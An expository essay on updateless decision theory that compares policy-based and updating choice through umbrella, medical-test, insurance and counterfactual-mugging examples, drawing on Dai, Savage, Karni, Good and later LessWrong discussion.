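# Do observations bear on utility for an updateless agent?

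## Events, observations and policies

Updateless decision theory is an account of rational choice in which an agent compares whole policies instead of single actions. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. The agent values each policy by the probabilities it held before it observed anything, chooses the best policy, and then takes the action that policy assigns to the observation it receives. In the more familiar Bayesian procedure, the agent revises its probabilities after an observation and picks the best action according to the revised probabilities. The updateless approach emerged around 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, credits its invention to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, who were contributors there.

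An updateless agent never revises its evaluation of a policy based on what it observes, so it is unclear what role observations play in its preferences. Most people would say that the worlds where they wake to a blue sky are better than the worlds where they wake to a storm. An updateless agent can also assign a number to each of these sets of worlds. It is harder to determine whether those numbers are useful, and answering that question requires some notation.

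### Worlds, events and expected utility

A world is one complete way things could go, including the weather, what the agent sees, what it does and how everything turns out. In the statistician Leonard Savage's classic model, by contrast, a state of the world leaves the consequences open until the agent picks an act. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) instead uses "comprehensive" states, which include the consequence, as worlds do here. Fixing an act in Savage's model produces such states.

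The set of all worlds is the sample space, and any set of worlds is an event. The prior, p, gives each world x a probability p(x), and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an event A, written P(A), is the sum of p(x) over the worlds in A. The conditional probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which is the share of A's probability that also lies in B. The utility function, u, gives each world x a number u(x) for how good that world is by the agent's standards.

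The utility function applies to worlds and not to observations. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, draws out a consequence: preferences of this form can depend on things the agent never observes. Two worlds may look exactly alike from where the agent stands and still differ in utility. Demski goes on to criticise parts of this picture, but he also sets out how its defenders get from worlds to events. They start with u and derive the expected utility of an event from the worlds inside it:

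EU(A) = Σ p(x)u(x) / Σ p(x), with both sums running over the worlds x in A.

The numerator adds up utility weighted by probability, and the denominator is P(A). Dividing by P(A) turns the total into an average, which is why an improbable event can have a high expected utility. Under this formula, the expected utility of an event with prior probability zero is undefined.

A small example illustrates the formula. An agent looks out of the window, sees clouds or a clear sky, and then either carries an umbrella or leaves it at home. Carrying it is a slight nuisance in any weather.

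| Morning sky | Afternoon | Prior | Utility if carrying | Utility if leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | Rain | 0.3 | 8 | 0 |
| Clouds | Dry | 0.1 | 8 | 10 |
| Clear | Rain | 0.1 | 8 | 0 |
| Clear | Dry | 0.5 | 8 | 10 |

Each row covers two worlds, one for each action. Suppose for now that the prior splits each row evenly between them, as an outsider who doesn't know the agent's habits might. The set of worlds in which the agent carries the umbrella then has expected utility 8, and the set in which it leaves the umbrella has 6. A set of worlds in which the agent takes a particular action is called an action event. The agent chooses among action events, and decision theory ordinarily compares their expected utilities.

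"The agent sees clouds" and "the agent sees a clear sky" are also sets of worlds. These are observational events, or branches, and the agent finds itself in one rather than selecting it as it selects an action. The formula still applies, giving 5.25 for clouds and about 8.17 for a clear sky. The arithmetic treats both kinds of event the same way (weighted by probability, each pair averages to 7), so if 8 against 6 is a reason to carry the umbrella, it is natural to ask what 8.17 against 5.25 is a reason for.

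Samet and Schmeidler's work gives some assurance that such comparisons are at least well formed. They study a "desirability" relation that ranks events directly, and prove that if the relation satisfies certain axioms, a probability and a utility function represent it through conditional expected utility, the quantity in the formula. The theorem does not address what an agent would use the ranking for.

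The values of the two branches also depend on what the agent does in them. If it carries the umbrella under clouds and leaves it behind under a clear sky, the values become 8 and about 8.33. If it always carries the umbrella, both are 8. Ranking observational events therefore requires an assumption about the agent's behaviour, either a policy or a guess like the even split above.

### Updateful and updateless choice

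*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010), a pseudonymous LessWrong explainer, contrasts Dai's decision procedure with the usual Bayesian one, which is updateful. An updateful agent multiplies its prior by the likelihood of the data and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. It then uses these revised probabilities to compute the expected utility of each action, and takes the action with the highest. On a tree diagram of the problem, this amounts to greying out every branch that does not pass through the agent's present state of information.

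Under clouds, the updateful agent drops the two clear-sky rows and finds a 75 per cent chance of rain. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, compared with 2.5 for leaving it behind, so the agent carries it. Under a clear sky, the chance of rain is one in six. Leaving the umbrella behind then has an expected utility of about 8.33, compared with 8 for carrying it, so the agent leaves it behind.

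An updateless agent greys out nothing. Once the agent fixes a policy, as AlephNeil puts the matter, the problem reduces to a probability distribution over branches with a utility at the end of each, which is all one needs to compute an expected utility. The agent does this for every policy and follows the one with the highest figure. The umbrella problem has four policies:

- carry in either case: 8
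- leave it in either case: 6
- carry under clouds, leave it under a clear sky: 8.2
- leave it under clouds, carry under a clear sky: 5.8

The third policy wins, and it prescribes what the updateful agent did. According to Yudkowsky, the two principles yield identical policies in normal problems. They may yield different ones in some "Newcomblike" problems, named after a puzzle in which a predictor arranges the payoffs according to what it expects the agent to do. AlephNeil describes the source of the trouble as a "telepathic robot", a mechanical part of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's strategy for some state of information, whether or not the agent has carried out that strategy yet. Such a mechanism can couple branches, so that the payoff or the probability of one depends on what the policy prescribes in another. An agent that has greyed out the other branch will not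 take this dependence into account.

Yudkowsky distinguishes updateful from updateless theories by which problems are fair to each. A problem is fair to an updateful theory if the payoff depends only on the agent's behaviour given the inputs it actually received. For an updateless theory, the payoff may also depend on how the agent would behave given any other input.

### Dai's first proposal: UDT1

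Wei Dai's original formulation, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), starts from the position of an AI's decision algorithm rather than from events and policies. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which represents all its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output string, Y. Dai asks what the consequences are of S returning Y on input X rather than some other string Z.

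The immediate consequences are computational, since any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and what it does next follows from Y. The choice of Y also has logical consequences for programs that never call S but run a different subroutine that always gives the same outputs. A physical universe is treated as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. Choosing an output therefore means choosing what happens everywhere that S, or something logically tied to S, receives the input X.

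The agent may not know which program its universe corresponds to, so Dai gives it a list of world programs, P1, P2, …, each of which can unfold in various ways. An execution history is one complete run of a program, and the agent's preferences concern these histories. If the agent cares about what happens in one program independently of what happens in the others, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function on single histories will represent its preferences. In that case, each history is a world in the sense defined above. For the general case, Dai defines utility on lists of histories, ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, with one history for each program, and the whole list then corresponds to a single world.

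On receiving X, the algorithm goes through the possible outputs. For each one it forms a probability distribution over the lists of histories, using what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal note, writes the quantity as

EU(Y), given input X = Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E), summed over all lists of histories E.

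M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the histories would be E if the algorithm returned Y on X. Each output has its own distribution, so the agent does not need a probability for its own action, such as the even split in the umbrella table. X appears in M to identify which call to S is being considered, but it does not appear in U.

Much of the difficulty lies in M, as Dai acknowledges. He treats two problems as open, how to reason under mathematical uncertainty and how to faithfully translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He also calls expected utility a temporary placeholder in this setting.

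Agents need to learn from evidence, and an updateless agent can do so without updating. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S receives the colours drawn so far and returns a number r, its probability that the next ball is red. It scores log r if the ball is red and log(1 − r) if it is white, and aims to maximise its expected total score. Dai's solution returns the number of red balls remaining divided by the number of balls remaining, which is the Bayesian answer.

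After a history of draws h, a fraction q of the remaining balls are red. The number r that S returns on h affects the score only in orderings of the balls that begin with h. Its contribution to the expected score is therefore P(h) × [q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r)], which is greatest at r = q. If the first ball was red, q is 4/9. The agent arrives at the conditional probability without setting the probabilities of the other orderings to zero and rescaling the rest, because the score in those orderings doesn't depend on r.

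### The correction: UDT1.1

UDT1, as Dai came to call this version, looks for the best output to the one input it has received. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, Dai (2010) explains that he had assumed this would amount to finding the best overall strategy, and then gives an apparent counterexample. Omega, the powerful being who sets the problems in this literature, copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses option A or option B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise, neither gets anything.

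Copy 1 has to work out what its choosing A implies about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, so the copies always match and get nothing. If instead each choice implies that the other copy chooses the opposite, both options appear to earn $10, so copy 1 is indifferent and might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they again get nothing.

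One commenter on the post rejected the appeal to symmetry because receiving "1" and receiving "2" are different situations. The objection has some merit. McAllister's M takes the input as an argument, so one could give copy 1 the belief that copy 2 will choose B whatever happens, and copy 2 the belief that copy 1 will choose A. UDT1 then succeeds, but nothing in its procedure guarantees these matching beliefs, so they have to be supplied separately. Dai's point was that considering logical correlations between copies is not enough to produce the right answer to this puzzle. He insists in the discussion that finding that answer was never the difficulty.

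Before using its input, UDT1.1 works out the consequences of every mapping from inputs to outputs that it could implement and picks the best. With two inputs and two options, there are four mappings. The two that give the copies different options earn $10 each, and the other two earn nothing. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie in the same way. Both select, say, "A on 1, B on 2", and each then looks up the option for its own number. In McAllister's notation, M(f, E) replaces M(X, Y, E), where f is a mapping, and the calculation does not depend on any input. An algorithm that remembers the chosen mapping never has to compute another expected utility.

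Dai offers the fix for agents who all have the same source code and preferences, and he doubts that it extends to agents who differ in both. The search also grows quickly with the number of possible observations; for example, ten possible observations with two actions each make 1,024 policies.

### What an observation does

Dai's mappings are policies, and UDT1.1 is updateless choice in the sense used from here on. Let EU(π) be the expected utility of following policy π, calculated from the prior, and let b be the policy that maximizes it. On receiving observation o, the agent performs b(o). The observation only selects an action from a policy the agent has already evaluated, and does not change the prior or the utility function.

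The agent still responds to evidence. The umbrella agent behaves differently under clouds than under a clear sky because its prior links clouds with rain and the best policy uses that link. Its utility function stays the same throughout. The agent can also assign a numerical value to each branch, but it didn't need to determine which branch was better to be in when comparing its four policies.

The claim that observations have no bearing on utility for an updateless agent could mean several things, even if we assume that the agent has a utility function, as Dai's formalism does and some later arguments do not. It could mean that an observation doesn't change the utility function, so the agent assigns the same world the same utility before and after seeing something. It could mean that an observation doesn't change which action is best. Or it could mean that even if the agent ranks worlds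 where it sees one thing above worlds where it sees another, that ranking never affects its choices.

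## A medical test: when observational events can be treated as unrelated

In an ordinary medical decision, an agent can rank one branch above another, but the ranking does not affect what it does after seeing the result. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of having a disease. A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 80 per cent of people without it (its specificity). After seeing the result, the patient either takes or declines a treatment that helps the sick and is a nuisance to the healthy.

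| Health | Result | Prior | Utility if treated | Utility if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | Positive | 0.09 | 60 | 0 |
| Sick | Negative | 0.01 | 60 | 0 |
| Healthy | Positive | 0.18 | 90 | 100 |
| Healthy | Negative | 0.72 | 90 | 100 |

An updateless patient compares four policies:

- treat only if positive: 93.6
- never treat: 90
- always treat: 87
- treat only if negative: 83.4

An updateful patient waits for the result before deciding. Given these utilities, treatment is better whenever the chance of disease is above one in seven. A positive result raises the chance to one in three, where the expected utility is 80 with treatment and about 66.7 without it. A negative result lowers the chance to about 1.4 per cent, where the expected utility is about 89.6 with treatment and 98.6 without it. The updateful patient therefore does what the best policy prescribes.

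Galanis (2019) describes dynamic consistency and consequentialism as the most widely used constraints on updating preferences. Dynamic consistency requires the plan that was best beforehand to remain best as information arrives, and Hanany and Klibanoff call it the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Consequentialism, as Galanis defines it, requires preferences after an observation to ignore forgone payoffs and events that did not happen. The patient satisfies both requirements. An updateless agent always sticks to its plan, but it can ignore the other branches only if the problem has a certain structure.

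### Why each branch can be solved alone

The value of any policy π is a weighted average over observations:

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × EU(o, π), summed over all observations o.

P(o | π) is the probability of receiving o if the agent follows π, and EU(o, π) is the expected utility of that branch under π. In general, both can depend on the whole policy. Two conditions remove most of this dependence. The probability condition is that each observation has the same probability under every policy. The payoff condition is that the expected utility of a branch depends only on the action the policy prescribes in that branch. Writing V(o, a) for the expected utility of taking action a after observation o, we then have

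EU(π) = Σ P(o) × V(o, π(o)).

Each action now appears in only one term. A policy can combine any action after one observation with any action after another, so the agent maximises the sum by maximising each term separately. P(o) is a positive constant within its term, so the agent chooses the action a that maximises V(o, a), just as an updateful agent does after seeing o.

For the patient, the terms are:

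| Result | Probability | Term if treated | Term if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.27 | 21.6 | 18 |
| Negative | 0.73 | 65.4 | 72 |

Every policy value above is the sum of one entry from each row, so the best policy takes the larger entry in each, 21.6 and 72. With ten observations and two actions, the agent needs only 20 numbers instead of one for each of the 1,024 policies. When values add up this way, the agent also avoids the coordination problem that led Dai to replace UDT1. His example with two numbered copies violates the payoff condition, because what copy 1 earns by choosing A depends on what the policy prescribes for copy 2.

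*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the same decomposition to explain when updateless agents act as if they had updated. Its conditions are slightly looser, because a choice in one branch need only have a negligible effect on the branch probabilities and on the expected utilities of other branches. The paper summarises the result as "UDT behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to".

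The probability condition concerns only the observation, so the action can still change what happens later. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni (2008) gives the example of a woman who takes a genetic test for a BRCA mutation before deciding whether to have her ovaries removed. The surgery lowers her risk of cancer but does not affect whether she carries the mutation, so her decision separates in the same way as the patient's. In problems with predictors, the payoff condition can fail, as in Counterfactual mugging, and so can the probability condition, as in Transparent Newcomb.

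### A ranking with nothing to decide

Under the best policy, expected utility is about 98.6 in the negative branch and 80 in the positive branch, so the patient has good reason to hope for a negative result. But this difference between the branches doesn't help the patient choose what to do after the result. That choice is between 80 and 66.7 in the positive branch, and between 98.6 and 89.6 in the negative branch.

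Branch rescaling makes this easier to see. Suppose we multiply every utility in the positive branch by 10, add 500, and leave the negative branch alone. A positive result is now far better news than a negative one, but the patient still takes the treatment after a positive result and declines it after a negative one. Any positive multiplier and any constant would preserve these choices, because the rescaling applies equally to both options in a branch.

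Changing P(o) has no effect either, provided it stays above zero and the probabilities inside the branch stay fixed. If 90 per cent of results were positive and a third of those patients were still sick, treatment would still be right after a positive result. (A change in how common the disease is would be another matter, because it would alter the one-in-three figure as well.)

Rescaling can, however, reverse the order of policies that differ in both branches. Before rescaling, never treating beats always treating by 90 to 87. With the positive branch multiplied by 10, always treating wins by 281.4 to 252 (omitting the added constant, which is the same for both). This makes no difference to a patient who can respond to the result, because "treat only if positive" ranks first either way. But a patient who has to decide without seeing the result can only choose between always and never treating,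 so the better policy depends on the relative scale of the branches.

### Savage's sure-thing principle

Savage put a similar idea about separate cases into the foundations of decision theory. Pearl (2016) recounts his example in *The Sure-Thing Principle*. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and regards the next presidential election as relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. Savage concludes that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

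The principle needs something like the probability condition. Pearl credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with a counterexample in which the election is for mayor and the purchase would improve the Democrat's chances. Suppose buying is worth 5 to the businessman under either mayor, a Democratic victory would leave him 100 worse off, and the purchase makes that victory ten percentage points more likely. Buying is better given either winner, but its effect on the election brings an expected loss of 10, so buying leaves him 5 worse off on average.

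Jeffrey's remedy was to restrict the principle to cases where states are independent of acts. Pearl considers this too strict, since it would exclude cases where people with certain characteristics are merely more likely to seek treatment. He requires only that the choice not causally change the event's probability. An updateless agent has to be more careful because, given the logical consequences that Dai counts, a prediction can violate the probability condition without the act causally influencing the observation.

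Pearl also describes a medical case, known as stage migration, in which branch averages mislead. Better detection moves people from the group labelled healthy to the group labelled ill, and average survival rises in both groups without any improvement in treatment. The patient's numbers can reproduce the effect. Suppose nobody receives treatment, so the positive and negative branches average about 66.7 and 98.6. A new test also gives a positive result to all the sick people the old one missed and to some more healthy people, 4 per cent of the population. The averages rise to 68.75 and 100 only because the new test changed who is in each branch, and the overall value stays at 90.

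Savage used the sure-thing principle informally to motivate two postulates, P2 and P3, but never made it an axiom, as Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) explain in *The Sure-Thing Principle*. Under P2, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them cannot depend on what those shared consequences are. The patient's preference for treatment after a positive result therefore cannot depend on what the plan prescribes after a negative one. Under P3, if one consequence is better than another outright, then replacing the worse one with the better one only on a particular event is also an improvement, unless the agent treats that event as negligible.

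Baccelli and Hartmann prove that each postulate is equivalent to a rule for reasoning case by case. Under P2, the agent can evaluate each branch separately. P3 also requires the ranking of consequences to be the same from one event to the next, but a given improvement may still matter more in one event than in another.

### What choices reveal about the scale

Karni shows why, in Savage's framework, an outsider cannot recover a common utility scale for the two branches by watching the patient choose. For each state s, we can choose a positive number γ(s), divide all utilities in that state by γ(s), and multiply the state's probability by γ(s). We then divide the new probabilities by their total so that they sum to 1. Expected utility depends on the product of probability and utility, and each product has changed only by a factor common to all states, so the new probabilities and utilities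 give the same ranking of acts as the old ones.

We can rescale the patient's branches in the same way. If we halve the utilities in the negative branch and double its probability relative to the positive branch, the probability of a negative result rises from 0.73 to about 0.84, and the expected utility of the negative branch falls to about 49.3. The positive branch stays at 80, so a negative result is now the worse news. All four policy values shrink by the same factor (93.6 becomes about 54.1, for example), so their order is unchanged. By contrast, multiplying one branch's utilities by 10 without a compensating change to the prior reversed the order of "never treat" and "always treat".

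Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, but according to Karni it does so by a convention that a given consequence has the same utility in every state. Economists call utility state-dependent when it varies with the state. For example, a payment of $1,000 may be worth more to someone who is ill and has bills to pay, or less to someone too ill to spend it. Karni objects that no choice could refute the convention, and that the resulting probabilities may not match the person's actual beliefs.

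Attributing the wrong probabilities and utilities to a person can matter when their actions affect the probabilities. Karni cites work on insurance in which an insurer makes this mistake despite describing a customer's initial preferences correctly. When new information calls for a new policy, the insurer may offer one that the customer accepts but that gives them no incentive to take the intended precautions.

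Economists disagree about how to solve this problem. Karni adds strategies, which assign an action and a bet to each observation, to the options people choose among. He then tries to identify bets whose payoffs exactly offset the direct effect of good or bad health. Baccelli (2017) argues that solving the problem requires preferences that go beyond choices.

An updateless agent doesn't have to infer its utility function in this way, because Dai's formalism gives it one. The result is still relevant to how the agent's ranking of branches affects its choices, because two such agents could disagree about which test result is better news and still make the same choices among all four policies.

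### Insurance before the result

Some choices come before the observation and have consequences in more than one branch. Suppose an insurer offers the patient a contract before the test. Under it, the patient receives $2,000 if the result is positive and pays $1,000 if it is negative. Assume the money adds to the utilities in the table, so the treatment decision stays the same.

The contract loses money on average, since the patient expects to receive $540 and pay $730. If $1,000 adds one unit of utility in either branch, buying the contract changes expected utility by 0.27 × 2 − 0.73 × 1 = −0.19, and the patient should decline. If illness makes money twice as useful after a positive result, the change is 0.27 × 4 − 0.73 × 1 = +0.35, and the patient should buy. The patient breaks even when $1,000 is worth about 1.35 times as much in the positive branch as in the negative.

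The patient therefore needs an exchange rate between utilities in different branches, which gives an updateless agent its first reason to compare them. Multiplying one branch's utilities by a constant or changing its probability can now change the decision. Neither would have affected the treatment decision, because both of its options lay in a single branch.

Even so, the patient can decide whether to buy the contract without knowing which branch is better overall. Adding 50 to every utility in the positive branch would raise its value from 80 to 130, above the negative branch's 98.6, but it would not change the decision, because it would add the same amount to the value of buying and of declining. The decision depends on how much an extra dollar is worth in each branch. A person could regard illness as a catastrophe and still have little use for money while ill, in which case buying the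 contract would be a mistake.

Karni proves that a person's preferences over strategies correspond to a sum of functions, one for each observation, if the preferences satisfy three of his axioms and there are at least three possible observations (counting "no new information" as one). The functions must share a unit, but each can have its own zero. Each function combines probability with utility, so the shared unit isn't enough to determine either one separately.

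Other decision rules do use the levels. The minimax rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld show that its choice depends on the scale. Option a loses 0.5 in the first state and 2 in the second, while option b loses 1 in both, so minimax selects b. They introduce a second currency, worth half a unit of the first currency in the first state and two units in the second. In that currency, a loses 1 in both states, while b loses 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so minimax selects a. A patient who judged policies by their worst branch would need to know how the branches compare even without an insurance contract.

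### Free information

The decision to take the test also comes before the result. Without the test, the patient's best option is to go untreated, for an expected utility of 90. The test raises this to 93.6. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general theorem about such cases. According to the theorem, a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out and criticises this result. The proof compares picking the best action separately in each branch with picking a single action for all of them. The separate choices do at least as well in every branch, and therefore in total.

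Because the comparison holds branch by branch, rescaling can't make a free test harmful, but it can change how much the test is worth. With the positive branch multiplied by 10, treating is the best option without the test, and the gain from testing rises from 3.6 to 6.6. So whether a test is worth a fee again depends on the exchange rate.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by conditional probability, and that observing does not affect the events on which the success of its actions depends. It also assumes that exactly one of the possible observations will turn out true. Ahmed and Salow question this last assumption with an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions. A glance tells the agent only that the hand is at one of three neighbouring positions, so when the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are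 even, so the agent pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on an even number, and loses. When the hand is at an even position, the agent loses in the same way by betting on odd. An agent who knows this beforehand should refuse to look.

They also consider people who violate the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two prospects to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect. In the Allais paradox, someone may prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, yet choose a certain $1 million when a further 89 per cent chance of $1 million is added to both options. If the person learned that the 89 per cent event had not happened, the person would face the same pair of gambles in both problems. At least one of the original preferences would then change, and in that problem the person may have reason to avoid free information.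 The decomposition does not apply to such a person either, because the person does not value a policy by adding up the values of its branches.

Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle, Conditionality, which avoids both difficulties. Under this principle, an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely and can choose any way of assigning actions to answers. Ignoring the answer is one of these options, so the larger set of options cannot be worse than the original. The agent is choosing among policies and doesn't have to learn the answer to carry one out. For example, the patient could leave written instructions with the clinic and never hear the result.

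A test is "free" only if it also takes away no opportunities. If the result becomes known before the patient buys insurance, the insurer will no longer offer the same contract, and a patient for whom it was worth 0.35 loses that amount. Galanis proves a related result, that public information never has positive value and may do harm in groups who share risks and whose total resources are certain.

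## Counterfactual mugging: a payment in one branch for a gain in another

The patient bought insurance before the test, but in counterfactual mugging an agent decides whether to pay for a gamble after learning how it turned out. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an encounter with Omega, who has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent knows that Omega predicts accurately and tells the truth.

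Nesov rules out most of the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn it anything later. It knew nothing about the game before the toss, so it never made a promise. Nesov also stipulates that the coin was bound to land as it did, so almost no version of the agent is collecting $10,000 elsewhere. This blocks an appeal to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some part of reality. With a quantum coin, a version of the agent might be collecting the money somewhere.

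### One action, two payoffs

The agent has a choice only when Omega asks for money, so its policies differ only in what they prescribe on tails.

| Policy on tails | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If each dollar counts as one unit of utility in either branch, an updateless agent pays. An updateful agent drops the heads column after seeing tails, compares −100 with 0, and refuses.

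According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, recommends refusing to pay. Evidential decision theory, which favours the action that would be the best news, also recommends refusing, because paying is no evidence of heads once the agent has seen tails. According to the entry, it is unclear whether timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, recommends paying. However, he has argued for paying if the game repeats, because paying now improves the chance of receiving $10,000 in the next round.

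In the medical problem, the agent could solve each branch separately because two conditions held. The probability condition still holds here, since the coin is fair whatever the policy says. The payoff condition fails. If a is the agent's action when Omega asks for the money, the value of a policy is

EU(π) = P(heads) × V(heads, a) + P(tails) × V(tails, a).

The same action appears in both terms, so the agent has to add them before it can compare its options. Maximising the tails term alone gives "refuse", which is the updateful answer, but refusing also sets the heads term to zero.

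The coupling doesn't require a perfect predictor. Suppose Omega is right with probability q, whichever policy the agent has. The expected value of paying is then 5,000q − 50, and that of refusing is 5,000(1 − q), because Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. At these stakes, paying is better if q exceeds 50.5 per cent.

### Branch weights as an exchange rate

So far, a dollar has counted equally in both branches. Let a dollar add k(heads) units of utility on heads and k(tails) units on tails. The agent pays if and only if

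k(heads) × P(heads) × 10,000 > k(tails) × P(tails) × 100.

With a fair coin, the agent pays unless a dollar on tails is worth at least 100 times as much as a dollar on heads. Suppose the agent is ill on tails and needs its last $100 for medicine, so each dollar is worth 150 times as much as on heads. Paying then has an expected utility of 5,000 − 7,500 = −2,500, and the updateless agent refuses. The agent needs this comparison between branches even though it has already seen the coin, whereas a patient choosing a treatment could ignore such comparisons once the result was in. As with the insurance contract, the agent needs only the exchange rate between dollars in the two branches, not a ranking of the branches as a whole, because its choice doesn't change the chance of heads.

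Seeing tails doesn't change the probabilities or weights in the inequality. The agent uses the observation only to select which entry of its policy to carry out. An updateless agent may still refuse to pay, however. It would refuse if it had placed no value on the heads worlds from the start, so that k(heads) = 0. If Omega offered only $101 on heads, the agent would also refuse if it valued a dollar on heads at less than about 99 per cent of a dollar on tails.

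Whether the agent should pay depends as much on its prior as on the weights. The discussion under Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) considers an Omega that asks for $10 in the real world for the sake of $1 million in a world that the agent thought incredibly unlikely. If dollars count equally, the agent should pay only if its prior odds on the other world were better than one in 100,000. Omega's belief that the other world was likely makes no difference, because the agent judges the policy by its own prior.

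The prior also determines which other branches enter the sum. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, a being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and asks for nothing. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 33 per cent. Once Omega has turned up, an updateful agent can forget about No-mega. For an updateless agent, No-mega still counts, because its answer to Omega determines what it would have received in the worlds where No-mega came instead. (One could also imagine a being who rewards those who would pay, and if the two are equally likely, they cancel out.)

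### Do the heads worlds still count?

An updateful agent can accept all of this arithmetic and still refuse to pay, because paying costs $100 and benefits nobody. The coin landed tails, so the worlds in which Omega hands over $10,000 are not actual, and nothing the agent does now will make them so.

Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agency, thinks the questionable step comes earlier, when the agent stops caring about the heads worlds because it has observed tails. He holds that an agent that would keep its way of deciding after reflecting on it doesn't care only about worlds that match its observations. He also doubts that such an agent needs to maximise expected utility at all. He answered the objection that an agent can't interact with worlds where its observation came out differently by giving a case in which it can. He thinks that if what the agent learns in that case doesn't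 count as an observation, then true observations probably never happen in practice.

The mugging supports part of this answer. What happens on heads does depend on what the agent would do on tails, so "nothing I do matters there" is false as a description of the problem. But the updateful agent can agree that its choice affects what Omega would have paid on heads, and still say that it has no reason to spend real money improving a situation that never arose. Demski describes a similar difficulty. In some problems, updateless reasoning makes the agent better off in the very situation where it has to decide, but in counterfactual mugging the gains go to other possible selves, in whom the deciding agent "does not even believe" any more. He says the claim that paying has the higher expected value depends entirely on one's prior.

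*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Martín Soto, 2024) likens updating in this problem to a change of utility function. The agent pays $100 if the coin lands one way in order to gain $1,000 if it lands the other, so committing to pay is worth $450 before the toss. An agent that tried to do well in both worlds before the toss tries to do well in only one after updating, and so works against its earlier self.

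The comparison is exact as far as choices go. An agent that updates on tails replaces P(heads) with 0 in the inequality, and an agent that stops caring about heads worlds replaces k(heads) with 0. Only the product of P(heads) and k(heads) matters, as it did when Karni traded probability against utility, so both agents refuse, and an observer couldn't tell from this choice which change had occurred. Unlike the other agent, though, the updateful agent can say that it values $10,000 on heads as much as before and has just learned that the coin landed tails. People generally consider it reasonable to change beliefs in response to evidence, while changing values halfway through a plan is harder to defend. Soto's comparison explains why the agent's plans conflict over time, but the updateful agent will want a further reason to think that the conflict is a fault.

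### The cost of relying on a prior

Soto sees a trade-off between learning, which helps an agent act well in the situation it is in, and the strategic benefits of coordinating with the selves it might have been, and he doesn't conclude that agents should be completely updateless. An agent that judges policies from its prior is bound by any errors or omissions in that prior.

His main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. A collision is the worst outcome for both. A driver who watches the opponent and then picks the best response will swerve if the opponent is committed to going straight, so an opponent who foresees this can commit and win every time. Each driver therefore has an incentive to commit early, based on vague first opinions and before learning anything that might make swerving look sensible, and if both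 do so, they crash.

Yudkowsky objected that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of agents who refuse to learn or fear information. In his view, a rational agent never needs to stay ignorant unless another agent makes itself worse off to punish it for knowing something. To him, learning means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted in the branch where it arrives. This may mean not taking the action that looks best within that branch alone, but an updateless agent never judged rational choice by that standard. Because information can't make such an agent act against its past self's wishes, he regards updatelessness as a protection against being harmed by information.

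Soto agreed with much of this. He accepted that an updateless agent can decide from its prior to follow a policy that responds to information, and he admitted that calling the agent scared was perhaps a caricature. But he argued that the agent must still decide in advance which information its actions will depend on, and can decide badly. No rule for making this decision works for every prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

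No-mega shows how a bad prior could hurt. Suppose the agent hastily gives No-mega a 50 per cent chance of being the one who turns up. Refusing Omega is then worth 5,000 and paying is worth 2,475, so the agent's policy is to refuse. With a more careful estimate of 1 per cent, paying would win by about 4,900 to 100. When Omega appears, the agent learns that No-mega did not come, but it still chooses as if the worlds where No-mega came had their original weight. An updateful agent would have used the evidence to correct its estimate. Yudkowsky's reply addresses the charge that updateless agents avoid learning, but it doesn't help an agent whose prior gives too much weight to worlds that it later learns are not actual.

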